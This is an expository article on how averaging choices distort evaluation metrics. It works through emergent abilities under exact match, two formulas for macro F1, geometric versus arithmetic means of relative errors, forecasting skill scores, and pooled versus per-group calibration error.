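This can change which training method looks better. Suppose a second method gives the true answer a probability of 0.4 in both runs, so its log-loss is 0.92 both on average and as an ensemble. The first method has a higher average loss (1.20) but a lower ensemble loss (0.69). A developer who will train and release one model should use the average loss. The ensemble's loss is relevant only to someone prepared to train and run every member.

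### Exact match and sudden gains

Many tests use exact-match scoring, which gives no credit to an answer with any wrong token. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. For ten-token answers, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the exact-match rate from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The exact-match rate can therefore stay almost flat and then climb steeply while token accuracy rises in equal steps.

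Because raising to a power is nonlinear, exact match also depends on where the weak tokens are. Take two-token answers and an average token probability of 0.7:

- If every token has a probability of 0.7, the exact-match rate is 49%.
- If every answer has one token at 0.9 and one at 0.5, the rate is 45%.
- If half the answers have both tokens at 0.9 and half have both at 0.5, the rate is 53%.

Differences in token accuracy between tasks raise the exact-match rate and differences within an answer lower it, so an evaluator cannot calculate the rate from average token accuracy alone.

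The shape of this curve mattered in a debate about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from the choice of metric. If log-loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly, but p^L appears to jump.

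Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models got some answers right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5, for example, has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions with ten-token answers.

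Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

Their formula is an approximation, as they acknowledge, because tokens in an answer are not independent. If a model got either every token right or every token wrong, the exact-match rate would be p, whatever the answer's length. Exact match can still be the right choice when another metric gives a smooth curve. Someone who needs correct sums can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits right, so for that person the models' usefulness does rise steeply.

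Later work found jumps that remained when the metric changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against their pretraining loss, the average log-loss on the training text. On the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval and on a set of mathematical word problems, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. On the two exams, they also tried continuous metrics, including the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained.

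Another of these metrics, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It improved somewhat even before the threshold, but it could have done so without the models learning the answers. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that gives each option 25% has a better score, 0.75, although it is no more likely to identify the right answer.

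Du and colleagues point out that pretraining loss is an average over very different documents. They suggest that a model may already have learned some patterns, such as adding numbers, while still predicting the rest of the text poorly. A smooth decline in the average could therefore hide a sharp drop on the few documents that matter for a particular test.

Averages over seeds can conceal jumps too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As model size increased, more runs fell in the successful cluster. Mean accuracy over seeds rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from low to high. A researcher who trains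 one model at each size is likely to see the jump.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the log-loss of the worst token in each answer. They found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, after resetting its final layers at random and training it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while the rest scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing, or better. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. Log-loss also formed two clusters in the 10% case, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

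These results partly support both sides. Individual runs jump even under a continuous metric, but the chance of a jump can change gradually with model size. The results come from small models and partly retrained ones, because training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much.

Clusters also make it risky to average token accuracy over seeds before estimating exact match. If half the runs have a token accuracy of 0.99 and half have 0.5, their exact-match rates on ten-token answers are about 90% and 0.1%, for an average of 45%. Averaging the token accuracies first gives 0.745, which yields an exact-match estimate of 5% when raised to the tenth power.

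The same problem affects learning curves. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a run learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task. Suppose three runs go from 0% to 100% accuracy after 10,000, 20,000 and 90,000 training steps. Their average accuracy passes 50% at 20,000 steps, when a randomly chosen run becomes more likely than not to have the ability, but the runs take 40,000 steps on average to acquire it.

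## F1 scores and relative errors: averaging quantities that are ratios

A ratio is nonlinear in its denominator, so an average of ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) measures how efficiently organisations use AI coding tools, partly through the cache hit rate, which is the share of a model's input tokens that come from a stored copy of earlier input. Suppose one employee gets 900 of 1,000 tokens from the cache and another gets 1 of 10. Their rates of 90% and 10% average to 50%, but adding up the tokens first gives 901 of 1,010, or 89%. Wong and colleagues add up first because they are scoring the organisation rather than its typical employee.

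With a single ratio like this, changing the order is equivalent to changing the weights, since 89% is the token-weighted average of the two rates. F1, a standard score for classifiers, is harder to reason about because it combines two ratios with different denominators.

### Two formulas for macro F1

A classifier assigns each item to a class, such as spam or legitimate email. Its *precision* on a class is the share of the items it assigned to that class that belong there. Its *recall* is the share of the class's items that it found. A filter that marks every email as spam has perfect recall on spam but poor precision. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

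F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower value. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but an F1 of 0.33.

To give rare and common classes equal weight, researchers often report "macro F1". Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name:

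- *Averaged F1*: compute F1 for each class, then average over classes.
- *F1 of averages*: average precision and recall over classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Suppose a test has 125 items of class 1 and 25 of class 2. The classifier labels 25 of the class 1 items correctly and calls the other 100 class 2. It gets all of class 2 right.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
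| Class 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Class 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average over classes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Averaged F1, the mean of the per-class F1 scores, is 0.33. The F1 of averages, the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, is 0.60 because both means are 0.60. The classifier labels 50 of the 150 items correctly.

The harmonic mean is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the F1 of averages is never the lower of the two. Opitz and Burst derive the exact gap. With n classes, and with P and R for the precision and recall of classes x and y, it is

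gap = [sum over all x and y of (PₓRᵧ − PᵧRₓ)² / ((Pₓ + Rₓ)(Pᵧ + Rᵧ))] / [n × sum over x of (Pₓ + Rₓ)].

In the example this is 1.28/4.8, or 0.27. The gap is zero only if precision equals recall in every class. Precision exceeds recall when the classifier assigns a class less often than it occurs, and falls below recall when it assigns the class more often. Since each item is assigned to one class, a gap means that the classifier overuses some classes and underuses others.

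Opitz and Burst also prove that the gap is greatest when every class has either perfect precision and zero recall or the reverse. Every F1 is then zero, and so is their average. If r of the n classes are of one kind and s of the other, the F1 of averages is 2rs/n², which reaches 0.5 when the classes split evenly. With an odd number of classes, the limit is 0.5 − 1/(2n²), or 0.44 for three classes. Real classifiers can come arbitrarily close to these limits but cannot reach them. If the classifier in the example made 2,500 errors on class 1 instead of 100, its averaged F1 would be 0.02 and its F1 of averages 0.505.

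### Which errors the F1 of averages rewards

Opitz and Burst compare two classifiers that each get 200 items right and 10,000 wrong. One makes all its errors in the same direction, and the other makes 5,000 in each direction. Averaged F1 is 0.02 for both, but the F1 of averages is 0.02 for the balanced classifier and 0.505 for the lopsided one. If a two-class classifier gets at least one item of each class right and makes errors in only one direction, one class has perfect precision and the other has perfect recall, so the F1 of averages cannot fall below 0.5.

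The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival to the classifier in the table makes 20 errors in each direction, so it gets 105 of the 125 class 1 items and 5 of the 25 class 2 items right. Its precision equals its recall in each class, at 0.84 and 0.20, so both formulas give 0.52. The rival scores higher than the classifier in the table on averaged F1 (0.52 to 0.33) but lower on the F1 of averages (0.52 to 0.60). Its accuracy is also higher, at 73% against 33%. Still, someone screening for a rare disease might prefer the classifier that found all 25 cases of class 2 to the one that found 5. Recall for class 2 would be a better guide for that person than the F1 of averages, which would be the same if the lopsided errors favoured class 1.

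*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) includes data from a competition on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, where two ways of averaging F1 rank two systems in opposite orders. One of the two official winners had recalls of 83%, 51% and 70% on the three classes, while the fifth-placed system had a more even 70%, 64% and 67%. The fifth-placed system has the higher averaged F1, by 66.0 to 65.4, but the winner has the higher F1 of averages, by 66.8 to 66.1. The organisers ranked the systems by average recall, which also favours the winner.

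The gap between averaged F1 and the F1 of averages is usually small for a competent classifier. Opitz and Burst found differences of up to about 2 percentage points in simulations where the classifier had no strong preference for any class. The differences were much larger for random guessing on very unequal classes. When 95% of items belong to one class and each item is labeled by a fair coin flip, averaged F1 is about 0.37 and the F1 of averages is about 0.50.

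Opitz's later paper examines the two formulas, along with other metrics, for five properties that users might expect:

| Property | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer never lowers the score, and an error never raises it | Yes | Yes |
| The score depends on which classes the errors affect | Yes | Yes |
| The score is a mean of separate class scores | Yes | No |
| The score stays the same if one class becomes more common | No | No |
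| Random guessing has a known ceiling | Yes, at most 1/n | Yes, always 1/n |

Averaged F1 is easier to interpret (third row), because a reader can trace a low score to particular classes. The F1 of averages has the advantage in the last row, because every way of guessing at random gets the same score, 1/n. Under averaged F1, a random guesser gets 1/n only by matching the true class frequencies, and otherwise scores lower.

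The fourth row is awkward for anyone who chose macro F1 to treat classes equally. If class 2 in the example had 125 items instead of 25, all still classified correctly, averaged F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.52 and the F1 of averages from 0.60 to 0.68. Recall on each class, and therefore average recall, would not change. Precision on class 2 would improve because the 100 misplaced items would make up a smaller share of the items assigned to that class.

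Opitz and Burst recommended averaged F1 in 2019. By 2024 Opitz was reluctant to call any metric better in general and mainly asked researchers to print the formula for the one they used. Only 23.8% of 42 overview papers from recent classification competitions printed it. One team in a 2023 competition reported that it had not known during training that the organisers were using the F1 of averages.

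### Dividing by a baseline

Relative errors raise a similar problem. Testers usually calculate them by dividing a model's error on each task by a baseline model's error. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 and 1. With B as the baseline, A's relative errors are 0.5 and 2, which average to 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. With A as the baseline, B's relative errors are 2 and 0.5, so B looks 25% worse than A.

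Jensen's inequality explains the contradiction. Swapping the roles replaces each ratio with its reciprocal, and 1/x is convex, so the average of the reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average. The product of the two averages is therefore at least 1, which means that both can exceed 1 but they cannot both be below it.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean is the wrong summary for normalised results and that testers should use the geometric mean. For A and B, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever is the baseline, so they tie. The running times below for three processors come from their paper. The normalised averages are calculated here, with all programs weighted equally.

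| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Average time relative to X | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average time relative to Y | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Average time relative to Z | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean relative to any of them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whichever processor serves as the baseline comes out fastest on the arithmetic mean. Dividing by a baseline's time gives each program a weight of one over that time, so a new baseline means new weights. With the geometric mean the baseline factors out:

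geometric mean of (a/b) = geometric mean of a / geometric mean of b.

Changing the baseline b divides every model's score by the same constant, so the ranking of the models and the ratio between any two scores stay the same.

Arithmetic means of relative changes are still common. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), on automatically written instructions for language models, reports an average gain of 36.1% over prompting the model directly, across 19 model-benchmark pairs. It warns that a pair with a low baseline score can contribute a large relative change. For example, going from 2% to 6% is a 200% gain and going from 60% to 66% is a 10% gain, so the arithmetic mean is 105%. The geometric mean of the two ratios, 3 and 1.1, corresponds to an 82% gain.

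*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing machine-learning research, also averages relative improvements across seven tasks. An agent can gain at most 100% on tasks where lower scores are better, by cutting the error to zero, but tripling a low score on a task where higher is better counts as a 200% gain.

### The case for totals

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". For Smith, the faster computer is the one that finishes the work in less time. Smith compares the three processors with a weight of 0.6 on program 1 and 0.4 on program 2. The weighted average times are 28 for X, 38 for Y and 32 for Z, which makes Y the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which make Y the fastest. In the geometric mean, Y's twofold advantage over X on program 1 outweighs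 its twofold disadvantage on program 2 because program 1 has more weight, but Y is only 10 units of time faster on program 1 and is 40 units slower on program 2.

Smith's remedy is to aggregate first and normalise afterwards. Dividing the three averages by X's gives 1.00, 1.36 and 1.14, and dividing by Y's or Z's would give the same ranking. Independence from the baseline therefore doesn't single out the geometric mean, because a ratio of totals has it too.

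Smith uses the same reasoning to choose the harmonic mean for speeds. Suppose two programs each require 100 million operations. One computer takes 1 second for the first program and 1,000 seconds for the second, while another takes 20 seconds for each. The first computer's speeds are 100 and 0.1 million operations per second, which average to about 50, ten times the second computer's average of 5. Yet the first computer takes about 25 times as long to finish both programs. The harmonic means are about 0.2 and 5, which equal total operations divided by total time.

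Like RMSE, totals require a common unit. They also require a realistic mix of tasks, since the total time on a benchmark matters little to someone whose programs are quite different. The largest tasks also dominate a total. To prevent this, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a geometric mean over benchmarks, though an electricity bill depends on the sum. In that paper, the rankings by geometric mean and by sum nearly agree.

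The geometric mean suits a developer who wants one model for many unrelated uses and values a 10% relative cut in error equally in all of them. A company that will run a known set of tasks and lose money on every error should use the total error.

### Zeros and near-zeros in forecasting benchmarks

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, cite Fleming and Wallace's argument for their set of 100 forecasting tasks, which range from energy demand to retail sales. They divide a model's error on each task by the error of Seasonal Naive, a baseline that repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios:

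skill score = 1 − exp(average of ln(model error / baseline error)).

The leading model, Chronos-2, had a skill score of 47.3% on probabilistic forecasts, so the geometric mean of its relative errors was 0.527.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, use both orders of aggregation in one score. For each of 190 variables, such as a commodity price or the popularity of a search term, they average the model's errors over many forecasts and divide by the baseline's average error. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios across variables. Errors for the same variable share a unit, so they can be averaged, and averaging before dividing prevents a single date on which the baseline is almost perfect from producing an enormous ratio.

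The logarithm makes the geometric mean sensitive to ratios near zero. Suppose a model's error is twice the baseline's on nine tasks and a thousandth of it on the tenth. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.80, but the geometric mean is 0.94, which makes the model appear to beat the baseline. A ratio of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other nine tasks.

Shchur and colleagues limit the effect of extreme ratios by clipping, which replaces ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. In the ten-task example, this raises the geometric mean to 1.18. On the full benchmark, a perfect forecast on one task then lowers the geometric mean by about 4.5% compared with matching the baseline on that task.

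As Shchur and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking is independent of the baseline only while all ratios stay within the clipping limits. Suppose model A has errors of 0.001 and 5 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 0.05 and 0.2. Against a baseline with an error of 1 on both tasks, clipping raises A's first ratio from 0.001 to 0.01, and B wins with a geometric mean of 0.10 to A's 0.22. Against a baseline with errors of 0.1 and 1, no ratio is clipped, and A wins with 0.22 to B's 0.32.

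The score also depends on the baseline when a model crashes. If a model fails to produce a forecast, Shchur and colleagues assign it the error of the baseline, Seasonal Naive, so the ratio is 1. A model that would have done worse than the baseline on that task therefore gets a better score by crashing, and a different baseline would give the failed run a different error.

*This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) introduces BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 sets of measurements from the software-monitoring company Datadog, such as error counts and memory use. Some of these stay constant for long stretches, so a model can forecast them perfectly and have an error of exactly zero. To handle these zeros, Cohen and colleagues use a *shifted geometric mean*, which adds a small constant, here 0.00001, to every value before taking the logarithm.

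The score then depends on the constant. If a model is perfect on 1% of tasks and matches the baseline on the rest, its shifted geometric mean is 0.89 with a constant of 0.00001 and 0.93 with a constant of 0.001. Adding a constant also breaks the factoring that made the baseline irrelevant, though the effect is negligible when all the ratios are much larger than the constant.

No shift helps when the baseline's error is zero, because the ratio is undefined. Cohen and colleagues move those series to a separate set, leave the errors unnormalised and take an arithmetic mean. Their model, Toto, has the lowest probabilistic forecast error on the main set, at 0.375, followed by Moirai-Base at 0.428. On the separate set of near-constant series, Toto's error is 0.025 and Moirai-Base's is 0.003. Cohen and colleagues observe that Toto's forecasts for some flat series are too uncertain, a weakness that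 dropping those series would have hidden.

When higher scores are better, a single zero gives a system the worst possible geometric mean. *When Agents Fail* (2026) rates the software that runs language models as agents by a geometric mean over several models, so a zero with any one model reduces the index to zero. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive to low values. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, which takes a harmonic mean of speed ratios over 498 programming tasks and raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001. Depending on the agent, the worst 10 tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum of reciprocals that determines the score.

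For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for 33.6% of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean. Raising that ratio to 1 would increase the harmonic mean by about half, but the geometric mean by just over 1%. The paper accepts that penalising severe slowdowns is reasonable, but a difference between two agents on this benchmark may come from a handful of near-total failures rather than the other 488 tasks.

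## Calibration error when over- and underconfident groups are pooled

Many AI models can attach a probability to each answer. A model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, it is overconfident, and if more are, it is underconfident. Calibration matters when software acts on the confidence, for example by sending automatic replies when confidence is above 90% and passing other cases to a person.

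The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a tester:

1. sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width
2. subtracts the accuracy in each bin from the mean confidence in that bin
3. drops the sign of each difference
4. averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

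Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 50 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right. A calibrated model would have got 54 and 24 right. The model is off by 4 answers in one bin and 2 in the other, so its ECE is 6/100, or 0.06.

Calibration error averages the gap between confidence and correctness within each bin before taking the absolute value. Some averaging has to come first because a single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.8 is off by 0.2 or 0.8 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. But if a bin mixes questions on which the model is overconfident with questions on which it is underconfident, the averaging also cancels real calibration errors.

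### Why pooling cannot raise the error

Suppose a tester divides N answers into groups, such as school subjects. For each group and bin, let D be the sum of confidence minus outcome over the answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

pooled ECE = (1/N) × sum over bins of |sum over groups of D|

size-weighted average of group ECEs = (1/N) × sum over bins of (sum over groups of |D|).

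The second line holds because a group's ECE is its total |D| divided by its size, and weighting by size undoes the division. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so the pooled ECE is never larger than the size-weighted average. The two are equal only if no bin contains groups with errors in opposite directions.

The proof requires using the same bins for the pooled data and for each group, and weighting each group's ECE by the group's size. If a model is overconfident by 0.2 on a group of 900 answers and perfectly calibrated on a group of 100, the pooled ECE is 0.18, but the equally weighted average of the group ECEs is 0.10.

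Cancellation can reverse a ranking. In this example, two models state a confidence of 0.8 for every answer, and the groups are equally large.

| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Pooled ECE | Average group ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 77% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Pooled ECE is the relevant score for a company that asks equal numbers of questions from both groups and only needs to predict its total number of errors. With model A, the company can expect 20% of answers to be wrong, and 20% will be. A customer who asks only group 2 questions will get wrong answers 30% of the time, so the group ECE is more informative for them.

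### How much cancels in practice

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among options the user supplies, such as categories for a support ticket. They grouped 1,065 test questions by type and number of options. A language model wrote and labelled the questions, so accuracy means agreement with that language model's labels.

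| Questions | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 63.3% | 68.7% | −0.054 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 12 options | 270 | 94.7% | 72.2% | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Rating on a scale | 89 | 66.7% | 58.4% | +0.083 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84.3% | 96.0% | −0.117 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The chance limit is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would stay below in 95% of simulated tests of the same size.

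The pooled ECE is 0.073, and the plain average of the four group ECEs is 0.143. The plain average gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 questions in the largest group. Weighting the groups by size lowers the average to 0.107, so cancellation accounts for about half of the difference between the pooled ECE and the plain average, and weighting accounts for the rest.

The cancellation was incomplete because errors cancel only within a bin. Laya's confidence was above 0.8 on 240 of the 270 questions with 12 options, but it averaged 0.63 on those with 3 to 5 options. The overall difference between confidence and accuracy, which ignores bins, was just 0.027.

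Temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibration, also failed when it used one setting for groups with opposite errors. The method divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence. When Khan and Misri fitted one constant to all the questions, the pooled ECE rose to 0.173, because the change that improved calibration on questions with 12 options worsened it on those with 3 to 5. Fitting a constant for each group lowered the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the plain average of group ECEs to 0.073. That average was 0.099 in a harder test, where they fitted the constants on six datasets and applied them to a seventh.

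They then looked for confidence cut-offs that would keep errors near 10%. With a single cut-off on the original confidences, Laya could answer only 6.9% of the questions. Recalibrating each group raised this to 46.3%. Keeping the original confidences but choosing a cut-off for each group did almost as well, at 45.4%, so most of the benefit came from treating the groups separately.

Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, evaluated a model of the same type on a larger set of 20,044 questions from 11 sources in 27 European languages. The pooled ECE was 0.016, while the average of the sources' ECEs, weighted by their number of questions, was 0.035. Both figures give every question equal weight, so a change of weights does not explain the difference. The model was overconfident on general knowledge and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical. Across sources, confidence minus accuracy ranged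 from −0.071 to +0.091.

Grouping by language instead of source would have revealed little. On matched questions in 26 languages, the difference between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and sampling noise alone would produce about 0.014. A tester can therefore find no cancellation in one set of groups and a lot in another. Imam also used these questions to choose between versions of the model, so the scores may somewhat overstate its performance.

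Pooling can also dilute one group's calibration error, even when there is little cancellation between over- and underconfident groups. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies software that watches an AI agent and predicts whether it will succeed, so that a tester can stop the run early. The study used almost 5,000 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, training the predictor on nine agents and applying it to the tenth. Over all the runs predicted to succeed, mean confidence exceeded the success rate by 0.019. For the agent based on GPT-5 mini, the excess was 0.186.

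Cao's counts imply that GPT-5 mini accounted for 235 of the 2,465 success predictions and about nine tenths of the total excess. For the other nine agents together, the excess was about 0.002. Cao had decided in advance that concluding calibration differed broadly between agents would require, among other things, a median difference of at least 0.05 between pairs of agents. The medians were 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions, so this requirement was not met. The GPT-5 mini error persisted when Cao changed the training agents and the tasks, but Cao could not confirm it on a second benchmark because the predictor made no success predictions for that agent there.

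In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured the ECE of LLaMA-65B on each MMLU subject. The pooled ECE was lower than the ECE on most individual subjects, which they attributed to overconfidence in some subjects cancelling underconfidence in others. Small samples probably explain part of the difference, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, but they report the same pattern on a dataset with larger groups.

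Opposite errors are likely when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models had an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but most were underconfident on the easier tests. One task was to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. As the range widened and the task became easier, confidence rose less than the true probability did. Mean confidence was 34.2% for guesses within one year, against a true probability of 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, against 92.0%.

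Sometimes all the groups err in the same direction. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types, so pooling those types would hide little of the error.

### Multicalibration and grouping loss

A model can be calibrated within each subject and within each level of difficulty and still be miscalibrated on every combination of the two. Suppose its confidence is always 0.8. It gets 90% of easy mathematics and hard history questions right, but only 70% of hard mathematics and easy history questions. If the four sets are equally large, accuracy is 80% in mathematics, in history, on easy questions and on hard questions. But the confidence is off by 0.10 in each of the four combinations.

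Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in 2018. It requires calibration in every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. In this example, a tester would detect the error only if the list included "hard mathematics". Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They point out that a model's confidence could be perfectly calibrated overall even if the model is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

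A model is exactly multicalibrated if, in every listed group, a share p of the answers given with confidence p are right, for every confidence level p. The approximate version used by Detommaso and colleagues requires each group's average squared calibration error to be below α divided by the group's share of the answers. The limit for a group with 1% of the answers is therefore 100 times the limit for the whole dataset.

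To reach this standard, an algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared error, weighted by size. It shifts those confidences by their average error and repeats. Because the groups overlap, correcting one can affect another, but each correction lowers the overall squared error apart from rounding, and the process stops after a limited number of rounds. The algorithm can overfit because some combinations contain very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting wider ranges of confidence at a time.

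Measuring calibration within groups still requires a way to choose the groups. Detommaso and colleagues formed them by clustering similar prompts and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead trained a network to place questions with similar calibration errors near each other, then averaged the signed errors of neighbours. They tested this on an artificial dataset with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled results looked nearly calibrated, but the network's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Across twelve language models and four real benchmarks, some model-benchmark pairs had clear regions of overconfidence and of underconfidence, while others had much the same bias throughout.

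*Grouping loss* measures what calibration misses when questions with different chances of success receive the same confidence. Let S be the stated confidence, C the average accuracy at that confidence and Q the probability that the model gets a particular question right. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, splits into three parts:

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q).

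These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the uncertainty that would remain even if the model stated Q every time. If every question within a group has the same Q, model A from the ranking example has a Brier score of 0 + 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16. It could remove the grouping loss of 0.01 by stating 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other. Model B's score is 0.0009 + 0 + 0.1771 = 0.178. A has the lower (better) score despite its grouping loss because it gets more questions right.

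In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from how consistent its repeated answers were. Confidence was close to accuracy overall and on questions about American and French people, but far from it for most Indian and Chinese people. Large errors in small groups can add little to an average over all answers, and here the estimated grouping loss was only 0.0021, out of a Brier score of 0.114.

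That estimate is a lower bound, because finer groups could reveal more variation. But the division becomes meaningless when each group is a single question. If a model always answers a question the same way, Q is either 0 or 1, and the grouping loss includes all the remaining uncertainty. A tester therefore has to decide which differences between questions a confidence score could reasonably reflect.

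### How noise imitates miscalibration

The main objection to group ECEs is that dividing the data raises them even when the model is perfectly calibrated in every group. Suppose a model states 0.8 for 2,500 answers and has exactly an 80% chance of being right on each. Its expected ECE is about 0.006, because its accuracy will typically miss 80% by that much through chance. If the tester splits the answers into 100 groups of 25, the expected ECE in each group is about 0.064. The triangle inequality applies to chance errors as well as real ones, so a higher group average does not by itself show that the groups differ in calibration.

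Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this *folding bias*. A measured gap between confidence and accuracy scatters around its true value, and taking the absolute value folds the negative part of the scatter onto the positive side. If the true gap is e and the measurement is normally distributed with standard error σ, the expected absolute gap is

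σ·√(2/π)·exp(−e²/2σ²) + e·[2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a perfectly calibrated model, e is zero and the result is about 0.8σ. The bias fades once the true gap is well above the standard error. In one of their illustrations, a true gap of 0.010 has an expected measurement of 0.025, while a gap of 0.045 has one of 0.047.

In the same paper, Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrate the effect with records from a large trial of heart attack treatments. They fitted a model that predicts deaths within 30 days, then tested it on random samples of other patients. They measured its error with a relative of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. The same model's average error was 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in samples of 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.0120 in samples of 500.

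Folding bias can make a model look worse calibrated for a minority group only because that group has fewer test cases. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared a set of images of light-skinned patients with a random subset of it the same size as the dark-skinned set. Most calibration metrics differed significantly between the full set and the subset. With equal sample sizes, the differences between skin-tone groups disappeared. Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so this result does not prove that calibration was equal across the groups.

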